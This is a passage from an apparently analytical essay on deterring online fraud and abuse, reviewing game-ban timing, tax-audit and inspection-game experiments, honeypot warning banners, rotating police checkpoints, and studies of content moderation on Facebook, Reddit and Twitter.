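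Trust is harder to maintain when the defender can choose which evidence to publish. Fudenberg and Pei (2026) analyze a sender who publicly commits to one test, then can privately run more and disclose only the results it likes. The sender never does as well as it would with full commitment if it would benefit from selective disclosure and the audience is unsure enough how many extra tests it can run. A platform that publishes one promised audit of its detector may face this problem if outsiders suspect it ran ten others. By contrast, *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who repeats an experiment privately and discloses a single outcome can sometimes persuade as well as one bound to a policy, if the experiment has the right design.

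### Delayed bans

When some online game companies detect cheating software, they record which accounts use it, let the players continue and ban them in a batch days or weeks later. The argument for waiting is that immediate bans quickly show sellers whether the company can detect their software.

Suppose a detector recognizes half of all new cheating programs, and a customer uses a program for 30 days unless the company bans him. If the company bans users within a day of detecting a program, a seller can test each program on a spare account and sell only those that survive, so his customers run no risk of a ban. If bans take 30 days, testing would delay each program by a month, so he sells them untested and half of his customers lose their accounts.

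| | Customers whose seller tests when bans are quick | Cheats who use untested programs |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate bans: chance of a ban | 0% | 50% |
| Immediate bans: average days of cheating | 30 | 15.5 |
| Delayed bans: chance of a ban | 50% | 50% |
| Delayed bans: average days of cheating | 30 | 30 |

These figures don't include deterrence. Delaying bans doesn't expose other players to more cheating by the seller's customers, because immediate bans wouldn't have caught any of them, and the risk of a later ban may persuade them to stop. But delay almost doubles the cheating other players face from people who use untested programs.

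Delay also weakens the penalty, because the cheat keeps what he gained while the company waited. Let μ be the value of a month's cheating, S the value of the account, and p the chance that he is caught. With immediate bans, a caught cheat loses both the month's gains and the account, so cheating pays if (1 − p)μ exceeds pS. With bans a month later, it pays if μ exceeds pS. If μ is $20 and p is 50%, an immediate ban deters him when the account is worth more than $20, but a delayed ban deters him only when it is worth more than $40. If he also gives next month's losses half the weight of today's gains, the account has to be worth more than $80. If he can replace the account for free, a delayed ban doesn't deter him.

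The delay also makes it harder to learn from the punishment. The beginner in the earlier example raised his estimate of the risk from 10% to 18% after a catch on his first attempt. If he plays 30 games before the company bans him, his estimate first falls to 2.5%, and he may tell his friends that cheating is safe. When the ban arrives, he may count it as one catch in 30 games, which raises his estimate only to 5%. If the company tells him that it detected his cheating in every game, which it can do without explaining how, his estimate rises to 78%.

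Each batch of bans also includes people who used different programs at different times, so cheaters learn less from a ban about what triggered it. Batches work best when nobody can predict their dates. If the company always bans on the first of the month, a cheater with a cheap account can plan to abandon it by then.

Some theory supports withholding information from people who learn by trying. *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (D'Antoni, Lehrer and colleagues, 2024) models a sender who wants to dissuade someone from an action with an uncertain payoff. The person can try the action in two periods, and each try gives him noisy information about the payoff. If the sender can observe his first choice, even imperfectly, her best strategy involves revealing information in the second period. One possible reason is that someone who expects to learn more later has less reason to experiment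 now. However, the model has no bans, and the sender discloses information about the payoff without changing it.

When each attack does lasting damage, the platform can stop the harm immediately and delay only telling the attacker that he was caught. A marketplace could hold a suspicious seller's payments for a month, then refund the buyers and close the account. The seller would learn he was caught no sooner than under a delayed ban, but he would lose the month's gains as well as the account. Honest sellers would have to wait for their money too. Platforms can also hide a post from everyone but its author without telling him, but an author who never finds out has no reason to stop posting.

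### How the attackers decide the choice

Announcing where enforcement is concentrated works badly when attackers can move. In the example with two kinds of drivers, secret patrols leave half of them speeding. Announcing patrols on 80 named roads leaves only 20% speeding if no one changes roads. But if more than 37.5% of the deterred drivers move to the other 20 roads, speeding exceeds 50% and secrecy is better. The Belgian drivers had little reason to move, because slowing down by 20 km/h on a 40-kilometer section added only about three minutes, and the alternative was country roads with lower limits and traffic lights. A fraudster can switch more easily, from selling tickets to selling phones, so a platform should define its closely checked group by something attackers cannot easily change, such as account age, rather than by what they sell.

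When attackers can alter their attacks, the choice between immediate and delayed bans depends on what share of them are beginners. Suppose that in the cheating example delayed bans deter all the customers of sellers who test their programs, while beginners use untested programs and don't respond to either policy. Delay then prevents 30 days of cheating for each customer and adds 14.5 days for each beginner, so it reduces cheating overall if beginners make up less than about two thirds of the two groups combined. If delay deters only half of the customers, the limit falls to about one half. Beginners who attack once and leave can't use what they learn from an immediate ban, so there is little point in hiding that information from them.

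A general announcement can reach beginners before their first attempt. Suppose they guess that the risk of being caught is 10% and would stop if they thought it was 15%. A platform that catches half of all attacks then gains by publishing its detection rate, provided they believe it. If the platform catches only 5%, publishing the rate would encourage them, so it would rather say nothing. But if platforms with better detectors publish their rates, attackers may infer from its silence that its detection rate is low.

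If a platform can only block attacks, and each attempt takes no money or effort, blocking doesn't deter attackers, so the platform loses no deterrence by hiding its detector. Showing attackers that they were blocked only helps them adapt. When attempts do take money or effort, the platform has more reason to be open about its detector, because attackers give up only if they know that most of their attempts will fail.

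## Controlled experiments: audits, patrols and warnings

Whether a platform should show attackers that it caught them depends on how people respond to being caught. A fraudster who updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule becomes more cautious after being caught, and one who already knows the risk doesn't change his behavior, but real people may do neither. Researchers have tested this by varying penalties, audits, patrols or warnings, usually at random, so that people who faced more risk otherwise differed from the rest only by chance. Most of the subjects were students, taxpayers or drivers, and only the experiments with decoy computers studied people who were actually trying to break in.

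### When the penalty rises

In theory, a heavier penalty in the inspection game makes inspectors check less and leaves the rate of offending unchanged. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested this with 196 participants and found that a heavier penalty reduced both inspections and offending. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) gives the detailed results of what appears to be the same experiment.

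The participants, students at the University of Leipzig, first earned money in a quiz. The experimenters then randomly made half of them potential thieves and the rest inspectors for 30 rounds. In each round, a thief could steal from another thief, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one thief and earned 10 if that thief had stolen. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the light penalty and others with the heavy one.

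In equilibrium, thieves steal half the time whatever the penalty, and inspectors check 5/6 of the time under the light penalty and 5/25 under the heavy one. The observed figures below give the range that covers the middle half of the rounds:

| | Predicted | Observed, light penalty first | Observed, heavy penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, light penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, heavy penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
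| Inspection, light penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, heavy penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

An early analysis by Rauhut (2006), *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, estimated that the heavier penalty lowered theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15. Tsebelis was right that inspectors check less when penalties rise, but the drop was much smaller than the 63 percentage points his theory predicts. Thieves responded to the risk they actually faced. A theft under the light penalty earns 1.9 points on average if inspectors check 52% of the time, while a theft under the heavy penalty loses 3.8 if they check 35% of the time.

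Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limited rationality. Their simulation of players who mix calculation with random choice matched the students' behavior when about half of each decision was random. They acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of randomness they assumed. Another possible reason is that thieves had more incentive to be attentive, since a caught thief paid €2.50 under the heavy penalty, while a successful inspection earned an inspector a net 10 cents.

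The experiment also gave players only 15 rounds at each penalty, and Rauhut found that they learned slowly. Tsebelis expected offending to fall only at first, so a longer experiment might have produced results closer to his prediction.

An automated detector resembles these sluggish inspectors, because it keeps running at the same rate when attacks become rare. The thieves' task was easier than a real attacker's because they learned after every round whether an inspector had checked them, even if they had been honest. But it was also harder, because every inspection revealed the truth and they could not disguise a theft.

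### The bomb crater effect

Tax experiments track how each person behaves after an audit. Mittone's *Dynamic Behaviours in Tax Evasion. An Experimental Approach*, the working-paper version of a 2006 article, describes eight such experiments, each with 30 economics students at the University of Trento. In each of 60 rounds, the students received an income and decided how much of the tax to pay. In the standard version, the announced chance of an audit rose in steps from 6% to 15%. An audit covered the current round and the previous three, and a student who had evaded owed the missing tax plus a fine of 4.5 times that amount.

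Payments fell after almost every audit, usually in the next round and sometimes for two or three rounds. Mittone called this the "bomb crater effect", after soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed no two bombs would fall in the same place. The effect appeared in the standard version of the experiment, in a version where the experimenters shared out the tax revenue among the players, and in one where they presented the task as a gamble without mentioning tax. It also appeared when a spinning wheel displayed the odds of an audit, so a failure to picture the odds doesn't explain it. A fraudster who thinks this way would post more listings just after the platform removes one.

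Students may cheat more after an audit because they misjudge chance and think a second audit is unlikely to follow the first, or because they want to win back the fine they paid. If they misjudge chance, everyone the authority audits becomes more likely to cheat, including the honest, whereas if they want to recoup losses, only those it catches do.

Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2009), in *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies*, tried to separate the two with 120 business students, also at Trento. In each of 60 rounds, a student earned 1,000 units and owed 200 in tax. The instructions gave the chance of an audit as 15%. An audited evader had to pay the missing tax and a fine of three times that amount. Compared with paying the tax, full evasion left a student 200 better off if undetected and 600 worse off if audited, so evading earned more on average at any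 audit risk below 25%. Students who cared only about average winnings would have evaded every time, but those in the group with randomly timed audits paid the full tax in 37% of rounds.

That group went through 270 audits. Students paid less in the next round after 53% of the 110 audits that found an honest return and after 37% of the 160 that found evasion. Kastlunger and colleagues conclude that students paid less mainly because they misjudged the chance of another audit, since the honest ones had no fine to recoup.

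The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an honest student could only pay the same or less in the next round, while a student who had paid nothing could only pay the same or more. Some honest students would also have cheated in the next round without an audit. The researchers' statistical model is a better test. It compares rounds that followed an audit with rounds that didn't, and controls for the previous payment. In the group with randomly timed audits, an audit made an honest return less likely. Larger fines were associated with slightly more honesty, whereas students trying to recoup their fines would have cheated more after larger ones.

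Kastlunger and colleagues still give recouping a minor role. Among the 59 cases in which a fined student then paid even less, larger fines were correlated with lower later payments (−0.47). But this pattern could arise without a wish to recoup. Fines were proportional to the evaded tax, so the students with the largest fines had paid the least. A student who paid 20 and then paid less must have paid below 20 the second time, while one who first paid 150 could then have paid anything below 150.

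### Early, late and predictable audits

Three other groups of 30 students also went through nine audits each, but on different schedules. One group's audits all fell in the first 20 rounds and began with three in a row. Another group had the same pattern from round 20 to round 39. Their average payments, out of the 200 owed, were:

| Rounds | Group audited early | Group audited late |
|---|---|---|
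| 1–10 | 123 | 121 |
| 11–20 | 144 | 117 |
| 21–30 | 141 | 129 |
| 31–40 | 104 | 125 |
| 41–50 | 82 | 125 |
| 51–60 | 71 | 104 |

In both groups, students were more likely to pay in full just after an audit, so the bomb crater effect disappeared. Kastlunger and colleagues argue that students learned from consecutive audits that an audit didn't make the next round safe. Timing may account for some of the change, because the early group's audits came while it was paying most, and its rounds without audits include the long decline at the end.

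The researchers audited the last group after every second round up to round 18. These students noticed the pattern and evaded taxes between audits. They paid 7,963 units in taxes and fines over the whole experiment, compared with an average of 9,620 in the other three groups. A platform that reviews a seller on a regular schedule would give him the same opportunity to cheat between reviews.

The early group's compliance rose during the audits and halved after they stopped. In a second experiment with 60 new students, the researchers audited the early group eight times in the first 20 rounds and saved one audit until after round 31. Payments held up until round 50. Occasional later audits may therefore preserve much of the effect of frequent early ones, though the researchers didn't test the two schedules side by side.

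Early audits did not increase total payments in these experiments. Over the 60 rounds of the first, the early group paid an average of 111 per round and the late group 120, a difference that chance could explain. In one of Mittone's experiments, however, the 15 students whose audits all came in the first half paid 28% more in total than the 15 whose audits came in the second half, and their payments didn't fall when the audits stopped. With groups this small, a few unusually honest students could have produced much of that gap.

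Mittone's experiments also suggest that auditing past rounds deters more than auditing only the current one. Students paid 257,061 lire in total when an audit covered only the current round, and 394,000 when it also covered the previous three. Extending it to the previous ten added only another 5%. A marketplace could do the same by searching a caught seller's earlier listings for fraud and charging him for those too.

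None of these audits depended on what the student had declared, whereas a classifier flags suspicious items. Kastlunger and colleagues cite two experiments on this difference. Collins and Plumlee (1991) found that compliance was lowest under random audits and higher when auditors examined the two lowest payments. Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993) found that a cut-off rule of this kind worked best. The bomb crater effect may be weaker against a detector that people believe is accurate, because someone who knows his own return triggered the audit has less reason to think he has used up his bad luck.

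### Warnings that are sometimes false

A defender can also try to deter attackers before catching them, as the parking city did by mixing true and false messages about its inspectors. *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) tested such a scheme on people who played an employee attacking a company's computers. In each round, the player chose one of six computers, two of which had a security analyst watching them. The game showed each computer's reward, penalty and chance of being watched. After choosing, the player might receive a warning, sometimes false, that an analyst was watching that computer. The player then attacked or withdrew.

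Suppose an attack earns 10 points on an unwatched computer and loses 10 on a watched one, and analysts watch a third of the time. If the defender sends a warning whenever an analyst is watching and half the rest of the time, a warned player has a 50% chance of being watched and earns nothing on average by attacking. If he withdraws when indifferent, he stays away two thirds of the time.

Players who received such warnings attacked less than players who received none, but more than the theory predicted for a rational attacker. The scheme may partly explain this, because a warned player who attacks anyway loses nothing on average. In the example, the defender could instead send false warnings on only a quarter of the unwatched occasions. The risk after a warning would then be two thirds, and a player would have a reason to withdraw, since ignoring the warning would lose 3.3 points on average.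 However, a rational player would withdraw only half the time, because he would be warned less often.

The players did not risk being identified or imprisoned, and the game had assigned them the role of attacker, so real insiders may take a warning more seriously. Real insiders may also know less about how often warnings are false, which could make them either more cautious or more willing to test whether a warning is real.

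### Taxpayers who faced real audits

Tax offices have run experiments with much higher stakes. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax office thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, threatening some with a certain audit and others with a 50% chance of one.

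In Denmark, employers, banks and other third parties report most income directly to the tax office, and taxpayers report the rest themselves. According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, auditors found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income reported by third parties and 37% of the income they reported themselves. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was about 2%.

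The prior audits and the letters both raised self-reported income in the second year but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion left to deter. The letters had a larger effect when the threatened probability of an audit was higher. The effect of the letters is evidence of deterrence in the strict sense, because recipients were chosen at random and the letters changed only what people expected. The tax office had not yet examined the new returns.

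The gap between 0.3% and 37% is less conclusive, because people weren't randomly assigned to types of income, and those who want to evade may choose work that pays in cash. Still, an independent report makes a false return easy to detect, and few people seem to attempt one. A marketplace could similarly have a courier confirm that a seller has shipped a phone, although a hostile seller might ship an empty box. Unlike online fraudsters, Danish taxpayers also couldn't switch to a new name or leave the system after an audit.

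Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied how long audits affect the tax people later report. They used British records from 1999 to 2012, including more than 53,000 self-assessment returns that the tax authority had randomly selected for audit. Audited people reported owing more tax than comparable people who were not audited for at least five years. This extra tax came to about 1.5 times what the audits recovered, so counting only the recovered money would miss more than half of the added revenue.

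The change came only from people whose returns contained errors. Among them, it faded faster when the audited income varied a lot from year to year. Advani and colleagues suggest this is because an audit gives the tax authority information. A taxpayer whose auditor discovers a steady pension of £8,000 can't plausibly report £3,000 the next year, but one whose auditor discovers £8,000 of profit from a small business can blame a later fall on bad trade. Fear of another audit alone would not explain why the type of income mattered.

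On this account, an audit reduces later evasion partly by raising the chance of detecting it. A platform could likewise make later fraud easier to detect by recording the phone numbers, photographs and bank accounts behind a fraudulent listing. But a fraudster can replace these details once he knows which ones the platform has linked to him, whereas taxpayers keep the same identity, and often the same sources of income, for years.

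### Fixed and rotating checkpoints

Drivers can avoid a check in more ways than taxpayers can. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, tested a campaign against drink-driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. They randomly assigned some police stations to hold every checkpoint at the location that seemed best, and others to rotate checkpoints among three locations. They also varied how intensively each station ran the campaign.

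Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, even though they were where the police expected them to do the most good. According to the researchers, drivers who met or heard about a fixed checkpoint could take another road from then on, but when the police rotated checkpoints, drivers couldn't be sure the other road was clear.

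Lazear's advice to announce which roads are patrolled assumed that drivers would not switch to other roads. Speeding drivers in Eastern Flanders had little reason to switch, but for drunk drivers in Rajasthan, meeting the police could be worse than taking a longer route home. If fraudsters on a marketplace can switch from phones to tickets, the marketplace could likewise rotate its reviewers between the two categories.

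Banerjee and colleagues also avoided having to interpret the number of catches by counting accidents, which measure the harm whether or not the police catch the driver. They counted accidents across each police station's area, which includes those on roads that drivers switch to. The counts still don't show whether people drank less, stayed at home or paid someone else to drive.

Unlike hostile attackers, drunk drivers don't coordinate their attempts, and they gain nothing from defeating the police. A fraud ring can post test listings in several categories at once and learn within minutes where reviewers are working, so a platform would have to rotate its reviewers faster than the police rotated checkpoints.

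### Warning banners on decoy computers

Researchers can observe real intruders by setting up decoy computers, or honeypots, that exist only to be attacked and that record everything an intruder does. Legitimate users have no reason to log in to them, so almost every login is an attack. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) used honeypots to test whether a warning deters people who have already broken in.

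Researchers ran two experiments, one on 86 computers and the other on 502. After an intruder got in, some computers displayed a banner stating that unauthorized access was illegal and that the system monitored its users. The other computers displayed no banner. The researchers recorded 1,058 break-ins in the first experiment and 3,768 in the second.

The banner shortened the time intruders stayed, but it did not make them leave immediately or reduce the number of break-ins. It had less effect on the length of repeat visits on computers with a fast internet connection, which are more useful to an intruder.

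Criminologists use the term restrictive deterrence when offenders continue to offend but limit what they do to reduce their risk. The shorter visits fit that description. The number of break-ins didn't change, but the banner had little chance of reducing it. Intruders saw the banner only after breaking in, so it could only discourage them from returning.

A shorter visit is not necessarily less harmful, because an intruder can take seconds to install a program that sends spam and then leave. Later experiments by overlapping teams therefore examined what intruders did during their visits. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, found that a banner announcing surveillance made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits. Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation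 on Target Computers*, found that a warning reduced activity among intruders with ordinary user privileges, but not among those who had gained an administrator's full control of the computer.

These results make it unlikely that shorter visits merely reflect faster work, at least for the less privileged intruders. It is less clear why the administrators did not respond. They may be more skilled and less worried about punishment, or more of them may be automated programs that cannot read a banner. An experimenter who sees only keystrokes and network addresses cannot always tell a person from a program.

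The decoy experiments come closest to a detection game with hostile attackers, but nothing happened to intruders who ignored the warning banner, and those who returned could learn this. The experiments also could not follow intruders to other machines. An intruder who cut short a visit to a decoy may have spent the saved time on someone's real computer, which would make the effect displacement rather than deterrence.

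### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

The students in Trento tended to pay less tax after a randomly timed audit, while audited taxpayers in Denmark and Britain reported more. The difference is largest among honest people. In the laboratory, just over half of those who were audited and found honest paid less in the next round, but British taxpayers whose returns contained no errors did not change what they reported.

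Prior knowledge of the audit risk may explain much of this. The students had read that the chance of an audit was 15%, so an audit gave them no new information about the risk, and any reaction had to come from something else, such as a mistaken belief about chance. Most taxpayers have only a vague idea of their risk, so an audit can raise their estimate, as a first catch does for a beginner in fraud. A reviewer of Kastlunger and colleagues' paper suggested that they should not have told the students the probability, which they had done to match Mittone's experiments. Repeating the experiment with and without that information would test this explanation.

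It cannot be the whole explanation, because students who went through three audits in a row became more compliant despite having read the same instructions. They apparently trusted their experience more than the stated odds. The contrast therefore partly reflects how the audits were scheduled, and a single audit at a random moment is the schedule most likely to make students feel safe.

In a real audit, the tax authority also learns about the taxpayer. If Advani and colleagues are right, British taxpayers reported more income after an audit partly because the tax office now knew what they earned. In the laboratory, the computer didn't use what an audit revealed to examine later returns more closely, so a student who had just evaded tax could do so as freely in the next round as before.

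The time between decisions may matter too. The students filed another return moments after an audit, while they still felt safe, but taxpayers had months for that feeling to fade. If the bomb crater effect wears off with time rather than with the number of decisions, it would hardly affect yearly tax returns. A spammer who sends hundreds of messages a day would then behave more like the students.

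Finally, laboratory experiments measure how much tax each student evades, while tax records show only what people report. After an audit, a taxpayer might declare more of the income that the auditor examined and hide more of something else, which a second random audit can detect. Kastlunger and colleagues cite an American study by Long and Schwartz (1987), which used random audits from 1969 and 1971. People who had gone through the earlier audit underreported only slightly less often in 1971 than others, and by as much on average. In Argentina and Chile, Bergman and Nevarez (2006) found that people who had evaded value-added tax complied less after being audited. That study compared existing tax records, so the people the authorities chose to audit may have differed from the rest in other ways.

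Professional attackers already know their risk of being caught better than these taxpayers did. A catch is therefore more likely to reduce their later attacks because the platform learns about them than because they revise their estimate of that risk.

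## Observation: users whose posts a classifier removes

A social media platform could test whether removing posts changes their authors' behavior by switching off its classifier for a random set of users and comparing them with everyone else. But that would leave threats and abuse online, and malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) drew a similar comparison from Facebook's normal operation. Cheng worked at Meta, and the team used the company's data.

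### Just above and just below the threshold

Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a first threshold, Facebook hides the comment, and readers see it only if they change a setting to show all comments. If the score passes a second, higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns its author. An author who has already broken the rules once recently also cannot post for 24 hours.

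Comments that score just above the deletion threshold are much like those just below it, but Facebook deletes far more of those above. If the two groups of users then behave differently, deletion is the likely cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Comparing users who write very high-scoring comments with users who write mild ones would reveal little about the effect of deletion, because those users probably differ in many other ways.

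The score doesn't decide every case, because users can report a comment that scored below the threshold and other systems can exempt one that scored above it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide the jump in later behavior at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion. Suppose Facebook deletes 10% of comments just below the threshold and 70% of those just above it, a difference of 0.6 in probability. If users whose comments scored just above it later break the rules 0.06 fewer times on average, the estimated effect of one deletion is 0.06/0.6, or 0.1 fewer violations. This estimate applies only to borderline comments. Deleting an unmistakable threat might affect its author differently.

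The data cover public posts and comments that adult users in the United States wrote in English from June to August 2022. They include 412 million comments by 1.3 million users. For each user, the researchers took the first comment within five percentage points of a threshold and gave more weight to comments closer to it. They then counted how many of the user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted, which they call interventions.

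If users could control their scores precisely, comments would pile up just below the threshold, but the researchers found no such pile-up. Users on the two sides of the threshold had also behaved alike before posting those comments. Slightly widening or narrowing the range of scores didn't change the results.

### After a deletion

For first offenders, meaning users with no recent violation, deletion had these effects:

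| Days after the comment | Change in interventions | Change in comments posted | Users in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.117 | −4.6 | 162,149 |
| 14 | −0.144 | −5.7 | 112,793 |
| 21 | −0.196 | −4.0 (not significant) | 84,592 |
| 28 | −0.192 | −2.0 (not significant) | 60,175 |

In the first seven days, authors just below the threshold averaged 0.23 interventions and 13 comments. Deletion with a warning therefore cut interventions by about half and comments by about a third. Some of the drop in interventions follows from the drop in comments, because people who post less give Facebook less to remove. Interventions per comment also fell by about a quarter, from roughly 1.8% to 1.3%.

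Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred users from breaking the rules but not from commenting, because the fall in interventions lasted and the fall in commenting faded. However, the figures are running totals. If deletion had prevented 0.117 interventions every week, the total after four weeks would be 0.47, well above the 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.29. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come early, and users did not later make up for the violations they had held back. The totals for commenting are less precise. After 28 days, the interval runs from 10 fewer comments to 6 more, so users may have caught up or may only have returned to their usual rate. The sample also shrinks from row to row, so subtracting one row from another only roughly shows what happened in between.

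Repeat offenders had 0.107 fewer interventions over 7 days and 0.277 fewer over 28 days. The change was not significant at 21 days, and their commenting didn't change significantly over any period. The researchers left the 24-hour suspension out of the count, so users' inability to post during it doesn't explain the fall. Repeat offenders reacted about as strongly as first offenders, although a Bayesian learner would react less to a second catch than to a first. Their heavier penalty may have made up the difference, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

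Hiding a comment had no significant effect on either group. For first offenders, the confidence interval at seven days rules out a reduction of more than 0.011 interventions, less than a tenth of the effect of deletion. According to the paper, only deletion comes with a warning, so this result fits the theory that unnoticed detection doesn't deter. But Facebook hides comments at a lower threshold than it deletes them, so the hidden comments are milder. Hiding might have had more effect on people who wrote worse comments, so the comparison doesn't prove that the warning made the difference.

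### Other people in the discussion

Deletion also changed what other people wrote. In discussions with 20 or fewer comments at the time of the deletion, it prevented 0.95 later interventions, compared with an average of 1.5 in discussions just below the threshold. The reduction was 0.88 when the author of the deleted comment was excluded. In longer discussions, the effect was not significant.

General deterrence is unlikely to explain why other users broke fewer rules, because Facebook doesn't show them that it deleted anything. They may have had less to react to, but Facebook normally hides comments just below the deletion threshold, so most readers wouldn't have seen those either. Perhaps the warned author stopped arguing, which left the others with nobody to argue with. Excluding the author's later comments from the count wouldn't remove the effect of his silence on other users.

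General deterrence is more plausible where bystanders can see the sanction. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of the streaming site Twitch by Seering, Kraut and Dabbish (2017), which examined whether banning spammers discourages others from spamming. Spam increased after a ban, but by much less than in comparable periods when the spammer was not banned. Fear of a ban could explain this, but a ban also stops the spammer from posting and leaves others with less spam to copy.

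### Fewer violations or fewer detections

The Facebook study counts only the violations that Facebook catches. If that count halves, users may be committing half as many violations, or they may be committing as many as before but wording them so that Facebook is half as likely to catch them. The marketplace's monthly catch has the same ambiguity.

Ordinary users sometimes evade moderation. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) found that after Instagram banned 17 tags used to promote eating disorders, variants appeared and became more common than the originals. People in that community wanted to keep discussing the subject, whereas someone who threatens a stranger during an argument has less reason to look for wording that the classifier will miss. Evasion probably accounts for less of the fall on Facebook than it would among spammers, but the data can't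 show how much less.

The absence of a pile-up just below the threshold suggests that users couldn't fine-tune their scores, but it doesn't rule out evasion. A user who replaces a threatening word with a code word might lower his score by a wide margin. Measuring evasion would have required checking a random sample of later comments by hand. Displacement is also possible. The data cover only public comments, so a warned user could have continued the quarrel in a private group or on another site.

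Even if users did break the rules less, fear of the consequences may not have been the reason. Facebook acknowledges in its policy that people commonly threaten violence without meaning it. Someone who makes such a remark may stop because they learn from the warning that it is against the rules. The platform benefits either way, but a fraudster already knows that fraud is forbidden, so he can't learn that from a warning.

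Most of these users also had little to gain from a violation. An angry comment gives its author a moment's satisfaction, but if he loses his account, he may lose contact with friends. In the attacker's rule, μ is small and β is large, so even a slight increase in the perceived risk could deter him. People who make money from attacks often have more to gain and less to lose.

The study may also underestimate the effect of deletion. Since Facebook hides comments just below the deletion threshold, the researchers compared deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing. If hiding a comment with such a high score already discourages its author, the full effect of deleting it is larger than the estimate.

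### Human moderators on Reddit

Srinivasan and colleagues studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Volunteer moderators removed 22,788 comments there between January 2015 and March 2018. They usually replied in public with the reason and explained how to appeal. A third removal within six months led to a temporary ban.

Users broke fewer rules after a removal than before it, but they might have done so anyway. Their violations had been increasing before the removal, and a person who has just lost his temper tends to calm down. Moderators took more than two hours to act in about 40% of cases, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. To separate the effect of the removal from that of calming down, the researchers compared these users' last comment before the removal with their first one after it.

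The researchers matched each of these users with another whose offending comment stayed up slightly longer. When moderators removed the first user's comment, the second had also broken a rule but had not yet been caught, so any calming effect of time alone should have appeared equally in both. The rate of violations fell only among users whose comments the moderators had removed. It fell both in the same discussion (1,139 matched pairs) and elsewhere on the forum (775 pairs).

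This agrees with the Facebook result and makes one form of evasion a less likely explanation. A misspelled insult might fool a classifier but would rarely fool a person. But moderators can still miss violations, and their removals were again the measure of rule-breaking. The researchers also counted swear words, which don't depend on what moderators catch, and found no evidence that removal reduced swearing. Users could have followed the rules better without swearing less, because moderators also remove jokes and comments that contain only a link.

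The Reddit study covers only the next comment, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted. It also covers only people who kept posting under the same name. Users whose comments were removed left the forum somewhat more often than other members, and some may have returned with new accounts. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite a study of Wikipedia in which users became more likely to break the rules after a temporary ban. The Wikipedia researchers didn't claim that the ban was the cause, and the same worsening temper that led to the ban could have led to the later violations.

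### Hateful tweets reported at random

An experiment on Twitter seems to contradict both studies. Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, collected 6,148 tweets, each by a different user, in July and August 2020. Nearly all contained a slur about disability, and the rest a term used to deny the Holocaust. He reported a random half of them to Twitter for hateful conduct and tracked the users for three weeks. Twitter doesn't normally tell users that someone has reported them, so a report should affect a user only if Twitter acts on it.

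Reporting users' tweets had no significant effect on how much time they spent on Twitter or on the share of their tweets that was hateful, which fell by 1.7%. Jiménez-Durán concludes that "content moderation does not necessarily moderate users."

The experiment is a weak test of the effect of removal because few reports led to one. Twitter removed 3.5% of the reported tweets and 2.1% of the others, so reporting 1,000 tweets led to only about 14 additional removals. If each removal halved its author's hateful posting, much as deletion halved interventions in the first week on Facebook, the average across all reported authors would fall by 0.7%. The experiment couldn't have detected that, since it couldn't distinguish a 1.7% fall from zero.

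Twitter may have punished more authors than these figures suggest. For about 6% of Jiménez-Durán's reports, Twitter told him it had found a violation, but he could see no sanction; it may have locked those accounts temporarily. If each of these cases also halved the author's hateful posting, the average would fall by about 4%. But Twitter would probably have punished some of the authors without his report, so the actual drop would be smaller.

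The Twitter experiment does measure behavior better. Jiménez-Durán scored the users' later tweets with a Google program that rates how toxic a text is, so his results don't depend on which tweets Twitter caught. Users could still fool the program with unusual spelling, but they had no particular reason to try.

The day-by-day estimates also make the three results look more alike, since all are consistent with a brief response that soon fades. On Twitter, hateful posting dipped for three to five days after a report and was back to normal by the end of the three weeks. Most of the effect on Facebook also seems to have come early, and the improvement on Reddit is known only for the next comment. The Twitter dip could also be incapacitation, since a locked account can't post for 12 hours to seven days.

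Reporting had a clearer effect on the people attacked in the tweets. They spent 13% more time posting and liking tweets over the three weeks, or about 13 minutes more a week. Moderation can therefore benefit a platform and its users even if it deters no one.

In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz studied a German law that fines platforms for failing to remove hateful posts. They found that posts became less hateful and that hate crimes against refugees fell. Deterrence may have contributed, but deleting more hateful posts leaves fewer online even if users write as many as before. Hate crimes could also have fallen because potential offenders read less hateful material.

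### Meta's higher thresholds

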